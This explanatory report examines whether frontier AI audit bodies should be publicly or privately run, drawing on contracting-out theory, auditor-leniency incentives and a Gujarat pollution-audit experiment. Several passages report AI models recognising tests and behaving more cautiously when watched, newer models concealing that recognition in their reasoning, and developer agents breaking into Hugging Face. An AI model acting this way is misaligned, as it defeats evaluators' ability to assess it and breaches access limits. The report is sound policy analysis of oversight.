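# Public or private operation of audit bodies for frontier AI

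## What an AI audit body does and who can run it

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the software through which people use them. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these systems and do most of the safety testing. Outside checks have mostly been voluntary and brief, but governments have begun to ask for more. Illinois now requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

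A government that wants outsiders to check AI developers has to say who those outsiders are, and US proposals vary widely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists independent auditors for particular uses of AI, private assessors who certify models (US bills call them independent verification organizations, or IVOs), a single semi-independent testing body, a government office that approves systems before release, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The usual division into "public" and "private" fits these proposals badly, because an audit body does several jobs and a different organisation can do each one.

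### The eight functions

"Running an audit body" covers at least these:

1. Writing the standard. A developer can only pass or fail against something, whether a statute, an industry code or its own published safety policy. The choice matters a great deal: New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools under a 2021 law, and the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the law's scope was too narrow to change what employers do.
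2. Licensing auditors. California's AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars anyone outside it from offering an AI audit.
3. Appointing an auditor to a particular case.
4. Collecting evidence, which means running tests, reading records and interviewing staff.
5. Judging the evidence and writing the conclusion.
6. Paying for the work.
7. Publishing the result, in full, in summary or not at all.
8. Enforcing, so that an adverse finding (a conclusion that the developer falls short of the standard, or does not adequately control a risk) has consequences.

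Lawmakers already handle standard-setting and licensing separately. According to the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised on some of this legislation, California's law SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), while Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how the state might license them. The federal and industry proposals differ most on enforcement. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, compares three of them. A congressional draft of June 2026 would let attorneys general ask a court for an injunction. Anthropic's proposal would let government block or deter the deployment of a model that outside assessors find too risky, and OpenAI's would give government only an advisory role.

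### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation measures, for example, whether a model can help plan a cyberattack or how often it deceives its user. An audit judges whether a developer's systems, claims or practices meet a stated standard. Evaluations can supply some of the evidence for an audit, but a developer could do well on every evaluation and still fail the audit. For example, its model might refuse all requests for weapons advice but be stored on a server from which any employee could copy it.

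Two recent examples show the difference between an evaluation and an audit. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before release. METR, another nonprofit, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts that review among the first frontier AI audits, at the lowest of the paper's four levels of assurance. At each higher level the auditor relies less on the developer's word, and at the highest an auditor could rule out significant deliberate deception. The top two levels are infeasible for now, according to the paper.

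The US telecommunications agency NTIA drew up a list of questions for AI audits, many of which could not be answered by testing a model. The questions in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) include whether the developer's data are of adequate quality, whether it keeps enough documentation for an outsider to follow, and whether it has an internal reviewer with real authority who was not directly involved in building the system.

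Congress has not yet decided whether it wants auditors to check compliance or test models. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that, under the June draft, an IVO would confirm that a developer complies with its own safety framework. Fathom reads the same draft as requiring IVOs to test the models with their own tools, and likens this to a crash test. A single organisation could do both, but checking compliance requires people who can read governance records, while testing models requires machine-learning engineers. A government that picks its auditor before deciding which job it wants done may therefore end up with the wrong staff.

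Auditors in other fields also sort checks by who makes them. In a first-party check, the developer examines itself. In a second-party check, the examiner has a stake in dealing with the developer, as when a bank tests a model before buying it. In a third-party check, the examiner has no such stake. NTIA found first-party checks more mature than independent ones in 2024, and noted that insiders have better access to the relevant material but may also be more forgiving. Some real cases do not fit clearly into one category. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. NPR points out that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, to promote Anthropic's AI tools to corporate customers.

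### How far inside the auditor can see

An audit also depends on how much of the system the auditor can access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) borrow three levels of access from software testing.

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. This is enough to submit several hundred dangerous requests and count the refusals. Gray-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word of the output or the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it generates before answering. An auditor who can read that reasoning may notice that a model gave a safe answer after its reasoning identified the situation as a test. White-box access covers everything, including the weights (the numbers set by training) and the ability to train the model further. The auditor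 can then retrain the model on a small set of examples to find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to display.

Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. In a current example, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four outside assessors, as each evaluation requires, access to model checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training), source code, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The conversations may be more useful than the files. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents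 gets no further than an auditor with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in use. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more, which is compatible with treating black-box access as the minimum. They point out that auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs and cannot separate the model from the filters around it when testing from outside. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only black-box access in January 2026. Deeper access makes the choice of operator more delicate, because anyone who holds the weights or a tested recipe for misuse can also leak them. Partly for this reason, some researchers would reserve the most sensitive tests for public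 bodies.

### Who can run one

Six kinds of operator are available.

A government agency does the work with its own staff and answers to ministers, a legislature or a court. A government-owned corporation also belongs to the state, but it can keep its own accounts and pay salaries outside the civil service scale. A publicly appointed auditor is a private firm or expert that a public body chooses and instructs. The EU's AI Act, for instance, allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

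The other three are private. A nonprofit has no owners expecting dividends, but it still needs money and access. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because they let it work with unreleased models and provide computing without charging it the full cost. A for-profit firm sells audits and keeps the profit. An industry-owned body belongs to the developers collectively. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has issued a first statement of good practice for outside assessment, but writing standards falls short of auditing.

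The same firm can fall under two of these headings, and its incentives depend on which one applies. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and separates auditors whom a public body appoints from auditors whom the audited company selects. Both want to be chosen again, which gives the first a reason to impress the public body with good work and the second a reason to be lenient with its client. The paper presents this contrast as idealised and acknowledges that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest too, often because they also sell consulting.

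Some bodies don't fit any of these categories. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, is a nonprofit corporation created by Congress. It sets auditing standards and registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms. The firms are private businesses paid by the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

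The table compares three arrangements. The first is OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) examines their terms critically. The second is the June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the draft's twice-yearly audits by state-licensed IVOs, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes its penalties. The third, from outside AI, is cybersecurity auditing at US nuclear power plants, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the public body. The table takes its division of the auditing steps there from Stein and colleagues.

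| Function | OpenAI's voluntary agreements | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Nuclear plant cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | OpenAI and each assessor, in separate agreements | Developer, in a safety framework that the law requires | Commission, with industry and outside experts |
| License auditors | Nobody | State licensing | No licence needed: the Commission uses its own inspectors |
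| Appoint to a case | OpenAI | Developer, from licensed IVOs with no ties to it | Commission |
| Collect evidence | Assessors, within limits OpenAI sets | IVO | Commission and the plant's own staff |
| Judge evidence | Assessors | IVO | Commission |
| Pay | Depends on the assessor; METR takes no fees from developers | Developer, which hires the IVO | Plant operators, largely through fees to the Commission |
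| Publish | Assessors | Developer publishes its framework | Commission, which withholds security details |
| Enforce | Nobody | US attorney general, in some cases state ones | Commission |

Both AI columns count as "private" because private organisations collect and judge the evidence. But the draft provides for licensed auditors and civil penalties, while OpenAI's voluntary agreements provide for neither. The draft would still leave the developer four of the eight functions, including the choice of auditor. Under the OpenAI agreements, the developer's control extends to the collection of evidence. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves individual members of the assessors' teams, and that it may choose which employees Apollo interviews and withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons. In the nuclear column, plant operators pay much of the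 cost of inspection but have no say in who inspects them.

Congress is still working out these details. A later bill by the same two representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would place outside evaluators inside the developers. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) lists who licenses the auditors and who pays them among the open questions for the next Congress.

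The main bodies at work today, with their legal form:

- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and tests models before and after release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a government body within the Commerce Department's standards institute, and has tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release.
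- The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.
- METR is a US nonprofit that evaluates how capable and how controllable AI agents are.
- Apollo Research, which Brundage and colleagues described as a nonprofit in January 2026, tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour and builds methods for evaluating it.
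- Vals AI is a for-profit company that measures how models perform on specialised tasks; it raised $40 million from investors in August, according to newmoney's *Η ασφάλεια της AI απέναντι στα συμφέροντα μιας αγοράς τρισ*.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, often appears beside these names. It studies and promotes audits, and its staff led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*.

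### Why outsiders cannot easily grade an audit

Two auditors could each report that they found no serious problem in the same model, even though one spent three months on the work and the other a week. A customer, minister or journalist who reads both reports may have no way to tell which auditor spent longer.

A clean audit result is ambiguous. It may mean that the model is safe or that the testers searched carelessly, because the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. A sceptical reader could settle the matter by repeating the tests, but usually lacks the means. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators work under confidential, one-off contracts, and that system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, often omit the methods and sometimes the evaluator's name. The field also has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit against which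 to judge an auditor's work.

An auditor can work hard and in good faith and still not fully know how a model behaves outside the audit. Models increasingly recognise tests, and Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Transluce kept the task the same but varied the user's identity, and found that models answered more cautiously when they took the user for an employee of an AI lab. The effects were small on average. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, and that newer ones no longer reveal this.

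These errors come to light slowly because the failures that matter most are rare. A poor auditor may go years before an event contradicts its findings, and by then the developer will have changed the system. The risk to their reputation gives auditors some incentive to be careful. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books, as proof that one scandal can destroy an auditor. It's a fair example, but Andersen collapsed after Enron's investors had lost their money, and an AI audit is supposed to come before the harm.

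Outsiders can sometimes see what went into an audit. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary disclosure standard, AEF-1, which covers working conditions and conflicts of interest. This allowed NPR to report that SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra but got four. Under the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated, with six days on site in all. They disclosed that they had handed much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Disclosures like these help, and NTIA called openness about scope and method critical. But they cover effort and access, and don't make the auditor's judgment any easier to assess. Evaluators also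 have a reason not to disclose, since admitting to only four days of testing makes them look worse than saying nothing.

Financial auditing has long had a version of this problem. The public tends to believe that a clean audit means no fraud, while the auditor promises only reasonable assurance, a difference accountants call the expectations gap. The problem is worse for frontier AI because a developer that hires its own auditor may want the certificate more than the scrutiny, and the people who would gladly pay for scrutiny (business customers, insurers, the public) can't tell whether they are getting it. An auditor who skips a difficult test or softens an adverse finding will seldom lose anything by it at the time. The same difficulty appears in economists' models of contracting out, and it makes it important who chose the operator, who can drop it, and whether it gains or loses by finding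 fault.

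## How profit, cost and expertise pull on an operator

People who favour private auditors usually give four reasons. A firm that keeps what it saves will look for cheaper ways to work. It can pay engineers the market rate, and it can hire people and change its methods quickly. If several firms try different methods, one may also catch what another missed. Brundage and colleagues put most weight on expertise and speed when they argue for audits by private organisations under public oversight. They write that most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists and to adapt to new kinds of model. They add that a largely private regime keeps any single institution from holding too much power over AI. Several of the paper's authors work for private evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which could expect more work under such a regime.

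All four reasons depend on conditions that may not hold. An auditor can cut costs by finding a better way to test or by testing less, which is harmful, so the buyer must be able to tell which it did. Paying staff the market rate takes a lot of revenue when the developer under audit is competing to hire them. A fast auditor still needs access and time, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who limit access and demand results on very short deadlines. Competition improves methods only if buyers reward rigour. A developer with a choice of auditors may prefer a lenient one, and licensed bodies that compete for its business may end up competing on leniency.

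The case for public operation rests on independence, legal powers and accountability. A government inspector has no client to lose, and the law can entitle it to demand documents and question staff. A private auditor without such powers gets only the access its contract provides.

These advantages are conditional too. An agency is free of client pressure only if ministers don't pressure it as a client would. Its powers are of little use if its staff don't know which documents to ask for. Accountability requires somebody who can judge the agency's work, and a parliamentary committee reading a clean audit result has much the same difficulty judging it as a customer does.

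### A theory of contracting out

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, worked out when a government should provide a service with its own employees and when it should hire a contractor. The choice matters because situations always come up that the contract doesn't cover, and then whoever owns the facility decides what to do. If a contract could specify everything, the government could make the same demands of its employees or a contractor.

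In the theory, one manager runs the facility. She can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. The benefit to society, B, and the running cost, C, are:

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service in the contract. Cost cutting saves c(e) in money and reduces quality by b(e). Quality improvements are worth β(i), net of their cost. The manager's effort costs e + i. Nothing she does here breaches the contract. She and the government can both see the change in quality, but neither could prove it to a court, so they cannot write a contract that depends on it.

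The best outcome for society maximises c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

A private manager owns the facility and can cut costs without asking anyone. She keeps all of c(e), while the loss b(e) falls on the public. To profit from a quality improvement, though, she has to persuade the government to pay more, and the theory assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. She therefore maximises:

c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i

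A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change, so the damage from a cost cut reduces what she can gain by proposing it. She also has a weaker bargaining position, because the government can dismiss her and have a successor carry out part of her idea. The letter λ, between 0 and 1, stands for the share of the gain that depends on her staying. She and the government bargain over that share alone and split it equally, so she maximises:

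(λ/2)(c(e) − b(e) + β(i)) − e − i

The private manager therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little, while the public manager does too little of both. Private operation always costs less in this theory, but its quality may be higher or lower.

An example with invented numbers shows how the balance can shift. Let c(e) = 4√e, b(e) = 3√e, β(i) = g√i and λ = 1/2, where g measures the potential gain from better methods.

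The private manager keeps cutting until one more unit of effort saves only one more unit of money, at e = 4. She saves 8 for an effort of 4, but the public loses 6 in quality, so the net effect is 8 − 6 − 4 = −2. The public manager receives a quarter of the net gain and stops at e = 1/64, where the net effect is about +0.11. The highest possible net effect is 0.25, at e = 1/4.

On quality improvement the private manager does better. She chooses √i = g/4 and produces a net gain of 3g²/16, against √i = g/8 and 7g²/64 for the public manager. The difference, 5g²/64, has to make up for the 2.11 that private operation loses on cost cutting. It does so only if g exceeds about 5.2. (Hart and colleagues assume that the damage from cost cutting never slows down as effort rises, which isn't true of 3√e. The solutions hold anyway, because the net saving c − b still rises at a diminishing rate.)

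The answer is very sensitive to how much quality each saving destroys. The table changes b(e) and leaves the other invented numbers alone.

| Quality lost, b(e) | Net gain from cost cutting, private | Net gain from cost cutting, public | Best possible | Private operation wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √e | +2 | +0.98 | 2.25 | always |
| 2√e | 0 | +0.44 | 1 | if g exceeds about 2.4 |
| 3√e | −2 | +0.11 | 0.25 | if g exceeds about 5.2 |

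The result also depends on how easily the public manager can be replaced. If λ is 1, nobody can replace her, and she puts as much effort into quality as a private manager would. Public operation is then better in the bottom row, whatever the value of g.

### What the terms mean in an AI audit

In an AI audit, b(e) is the quality lost when the auditor reuses last year's test questions, sends junior staff, skips the interviews or has software grade answers that an expert ought to read. The auditor could do all of this and still report truthfully that it had assessed the model's ability to assist in cyberattacks. For this kind of reason, Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation will shrink to streamlined checklists. The quality term, β(i), would cover improvements such as a new way to detect that a model has recognised a test, or the decision to follow up an odd result that nobody had asked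 about.

For frontier AI, the harm from cost-cutting and the value of private innovation are probably both large, and the first favours public operation while the second favours private. The theory is more useful when applied to separate parts of an audit. For example, an auditor may need to confirm that a developer keeps the records its safety policy promises. A contract can list those records, so an auditor that cuts costs can do little harm, and private operation looks safe. A search for dangerous abilities that the model normally hides is harder to assign. A thin search can produce the same report as a thorough one, which favours public staff, but the methods are immature, so private innovation would be valuable. Stein and colleagues propose a similar division on different grounds, namely risk, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of verification. They want public bodies directly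 involved in safety-critical tests with gray-box or white-box access, and think private auditors may be more efficient at governance and security audits.

Hart and colleagues apply the theory to other services, two of which partly resemble AI audits. They favour private weapons makers, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and because innovation matters so much. They favour a public foreign service, because governments keep changing what they want from it and a contractor could charge heavily for each change. An audit contract might have the same problem with changes when a new model needs tests that nobody had foreseen. Agreeing in advance on a daily rate for extra work would help.

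Competition can make private operation work when customers can judge quality, because a supplier then loses income whenever it saves money by lowering quality and earns the full value of every improvement. Hart and colleagues think this could work for schools but much less well for hospitals, since patients often can't tell when a hospital has withheld care to save money. Readers of AI audits are more like the patients, because they often can't tell when an auditor has skipped work to save money.

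The theory also assumes that the government can see quality even though it can't prove it in court. The government may not be able to see the quality of an AI audit at all, in which case it has no reason to pay extra for a better test, and the private operator loses some of its advantage on β. The theory further assumes that the buyer wants quality, but a developer hiring its own auditor may not.

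### Evidence from prisons

Hart and colleagues tested their reasoning against American prisons, where private companies held about 3 percent of prisoners in the mid-1990s. Private prisons were perhaps 10 percent cheaper per prisoner, mostly because public guards earned about 15 percent more.

The evidence on quality was thin. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. Guards at the private prison used force 30 times, compared with 4 and 6 times at the state prisons. The state's evaluators still thought highly of all three prisons and gave the injury figures little weight, since the prisons may have recorded incidents differently. A survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico found that quality was better in the private one.

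The company ESMOR won a federal immigration service contract for a detention centre in New Jersey with a low bid that assumed low wages. It hired guards with experience guarding warehouses, which the contract allowed, but gave them less training than the contract required. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration service had officials on site, but ESMOR told its guards not to share information with them, and the service failed to use the powers it had.

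Evidence from a few prisons can't show how private operators behave in general. But the New Jersey case is a warning to any government that plans to contract out AI audits because it lacks experts. It will still need some experts of its own to notice when the contractor skimps on the audits.

### When leniency pays

An auditor that depends on a developer for future work has a further reason to go easy. Suppose it has found a problem and must decide whether to report it in full. Looking only at money, leniency pays when

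(chance of losing the client × value of the client) > (chance of exposure × penalty)

where the chance of losing the client means the extra risk that an adverse finding creates.

In an invented example, a developer brings its auditor $2 million in profit a year, and the auditor hopes to keep it as a client for five years, so the client is worth $10 million. An adverse finding raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of $3 million. If the auditor is lenient, there is a 2 percent chance that someone finds out, which would cost it $50 million in fines and lost business, an expected loss of $1 million. Leniency therefore leaves the auditor $2 million better off in expectation. The auditor can be lenient without lying, by giving the developer the benefit of the doubt on a close call.

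Kalkar and colleagues describe the same incentive and compare it to the one in the credit rating market before 2008, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could try another.

A regulator can act on every term:

- **The chance of losing the client.** If a public body appoints the auditor for a fixed term and the developer can't dismiss it, this chance falls towards zero. In the example, leniency stops paying once it drops below 10 percent.
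- **The value of the client.** A limit on how long an auditor may serve the same developer would reduce this, as would a ban on selling it other services. The value would have to fall below about $3.3 million. That is difficult with so few frontier developers, since each can make up a large part of an auditor's income. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, the German payments company, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients.
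- **The chance of exposure.** Repeat audits and protection for whistleblowers raise it. It would have to exceed 6 percent, three times the starting figure.
- **The penalty.** It would have to exceed $150 million. A law can set a fine that high, but an auditor with $10 million in assets can lose only $10 million. For such a firm the chance of exposure would have to pass 30 percent.

Smaller changes can work in combination. If the regulator halves the chance of losing the client and doubles the chance of exposure, honesty becomes the more profitable choice, by $2 million to $1.5 million. Economists changed several of these terms at once in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

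The calculation leaves out professional pride, which keeps many auditors honest when financial incentives would not. It also leaves out the other developers, who may avoid an auditor they hear is strict.

An evaluator can fear losing access to a developer's models just as it can fear losing fees. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree on access rights before a review begins, so that a developer is less able to restrict access when the evaluator pursues a worrying finding. This protects the current review, but the evaluator may still worry about whether it will be invited to do the next one.

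*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the risk that depending on developers' money makes an evaluator's results less informative. One of its real-world reference points is Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, where Meta privately tested 27 model variants before releasing Llama 4.

### What nonprofit status changes

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that this rule makes nonprofits useful where customers can't check what they have paid for, a problem he called contract failure. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* illustrates his argument with a donor who pays for famine relief abroad and can't see whether a profit-making company spent the money on it.

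Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) modelled the idea algebraically in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. An entrepreneur takes payment, then chooses quality, q, which costs her k(q) to provide. She loses r in reputation or peace of mind for each unit of quality she holds back. In a for-profit firm she keeps whatever she saves, so she raises quality until k′(q) = r, where k′(q) is the cost of one more unit. In a nonprofit she can take the surplus only as perquisites, such as a better office or longer holidays, which are worth a fraction δ of the same amount in cash. She therefore raises quality further, until δk′(q) = r. With invented values of k(q) = q²/2, r = 1 and δ = 1/2, the for-profit firm delivers a quality of 1 and the nonprofit delivers 2.

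If r is zero, however, both deliver nothing, because the bar on distributing profit can strengthen an operator's existing concern for quality but cannot create it. Reputation gives an AI auditor only a weak reason to be thorough, so a nonprofit auditor's quality depends heavily on whether its staff care about the mission. Glaeser and Shleifer expect founders who do care to prefer the nonprofit form, at least under their main assumptions. Their closest example to an audit body is the Gemological Institute of America, which certifies the quality of diamonds. They suppose it is a nonprofit partly to assure buyers that sellers will find it hard to corrupt.

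Others doubt that legal form matters so much. Hansmann himself thought contract failure was a much weaker problem for nonprofits that sell services, such as nursing homes, than for those that depend on donations. An auditor that charges developers looks like a seller of services, although the public that relies on its report is more like a donor to famine relief. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and objects to comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating, because a nonprofit manager with less to gain may also have less to lose.

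The rule also does little about waste. Without shareholders who demand profits, a nonprofit can become inefficient or spend money on activities that its supporters wouldn't choose to fund. *Agents Without Principals* points out that this waste might cost more than the profits a firm would have paid out, and that nonprofit status can't help anyone choose between two nonprofits. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, found significant signs that elite workers had captured hospitals, museums, universities and the church, though all four still did their basic jobs reasonably well, probably because they had to compete. Researchers in an audit body might similarly favor publishable experiments over checking access logs.

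Donors also influence how a nonprofit operates. In Glaeser and Shleifer's theory, donations improve quality because a manager who already has plenty of perquisites gains less from cutting quality to pay for more. The effect weakens as the nonprofit finds other income, and Glaeser and Shleifer offer this as a reason why some wealthy nonprofits try to stay short of cash. A donor who wants rigorous audits can therefore do a lot of good. But a donor who owns shares in a developer might not want rigorous audits, and one who has campaigned on the dangers of AI might hope for alarming results.

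Finally, a nonprofit might not remain one. Its status reassures customers only if the founders can't convert it into a company and keep the surplus. US nonprofit hospitals have converted, under restrictions on how the new owners may use the profits. A regulator could deal with this by making an auditor's licence lapse if the auditor changes its legal form.

### How government bodies fail

Public operation removes the fee-paying client but brings other problems that can do as much damage, the most obvious being low pay. A government salary scale may offer a machine-learning engineer a fraction of what a developer would pay, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest shielding even the body that licenses auditors from government salary caps and funding restrictions. Hart and colleagues leave this problem out because their theory assumes that the same manager runs the facility whether it is public or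 private. If the salary scale leaves the public body with a less able manager, private operation looks better than their formulas imply.

Hiring rules meant to prevent favouritism make matters worse. Filling a post can take months, and a developer may release a new model in that time. An agency can borrow experts or contract for them, but then faces the New Jersey problem of supervising people who know more than it does. Staff who do join may see the developers as their next employers. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between audit work and the industry, in either direction, but these also make badly paid posts harder to fill.

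Ministers can put the same pressure on a public auditor that a client puts on a private one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agency has a budget of $60 million, and that an adverse finding against a developer the government regards as a national asset adds 10 percentage points to the chance that ministers will halve the budget. The expected loss is $3 million, the same as the private auditor's in the earlier example. A government in dispute with a company could also push its inspectors towards an adverse finding, and the company would have no other auditor to turn to. A fixed term for the agency's head and a duty to publish findings would make both kinds of interference harder.

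However, a public body often has less to fear from doing poor work than a firm does. It has no customers who can leave, and an agency that spends a week on a test that needed three months will probably receive the same budget next year. If the model later causes a disaster, the legislature may even give the agency more money so that it can do better. Rewards for good work are weak too, because an inspector who invents a better test gains little if her superiors can use it without her. Hart and colleagues' theory represents this with a low λ.

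The people who choose between public and private operation may also have bad motives. Hart and colleagues argue that a politician who takes bribes will want to privatise, because a secure contract is worth more to the winner than a job from which a later official can dismiss him. A politician who rewards supporters with public jobs will want to keep the work inside government. They argue that a lazy politician weakens the case for contracting out, because he will write a poor contract that the government is stuck with. The relative danger of these failings varies by country.

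Public bodies can also drift into serving the industry they oversee. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation, which operates "primarily for" their benefit. The state can forbid, compel, tax and subsidise, so a company has a great deal to gain by influencing it, while each member of the public has too little at stake to resist. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that readers now identify the article with "regulatory capture", a phrase Stigler never used in it.

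Stigler's rule is too strong. A critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses, and the economist Sam Peltzman has defended a less absolute version. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his point that even rules that improve safety can protect large companies from competition. Drug approval is expensive, and established manufacturers can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators. A demanding AI audit could have the same effect, because OpenAI or Anthropic could afford one every six months and a new competitor might not be able to. A large developer's support for strict audits is therefore weak evidence that the audits would constrain that developer.

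Capture is still a risk under private operation. An organization still has to license the auditors and write the standard they apply, and developers have as much reason to influence that organization as they would a public inspector.

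## What inspection data show about who picks and pays the inspector

The theory so far predicts that auditors will be lenient with clients who can replace them. Researchers have tested this in trades where inspectors do the same job thousands of times and someone can, at least sometimes, check their findings.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. The plant hires and pays a certified private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and files a report with the state's pollution board. Auditors need recertification every two years, can serve a plant for at most three years in a row and can lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Most were textile plants, where a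 proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price they were paid, many auditors presumably skipped some of the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

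1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin.
3. Staff from engineering colleges went back to a random 20 percent of the readings and measured again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not when one would happen.
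4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise re-checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Auditors under the old system reported false readings. For particulates, the dust and soot from a plant's boiler, they reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit, but re-checks found 59 percent over it. Nearly three quarters of the reported figures fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. The re-check readings did not cluster there, as they would have if plants had been aiming to comply by a narrow margin.

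| | Plant hired its own auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, in audit reports | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, in re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: share within the limit, audit reports minus re-checks | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but the remaining gap between 39 and 14 percent shows that some continued.

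In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers assigned it to a plant than when the plant hired it. So the improvement didn't come from better firms joining the new system. This may be the study's most useful result for choosing between operators, because the same private firms produced bad audits under one set of terms and much better ones under the other.

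Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

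The share of readings within the limit barely changed because the worst polluters made nearly all the reductions in pollution. The board's penalties probably explain why truthful audits mainly changed what these plants did. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70 percent when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

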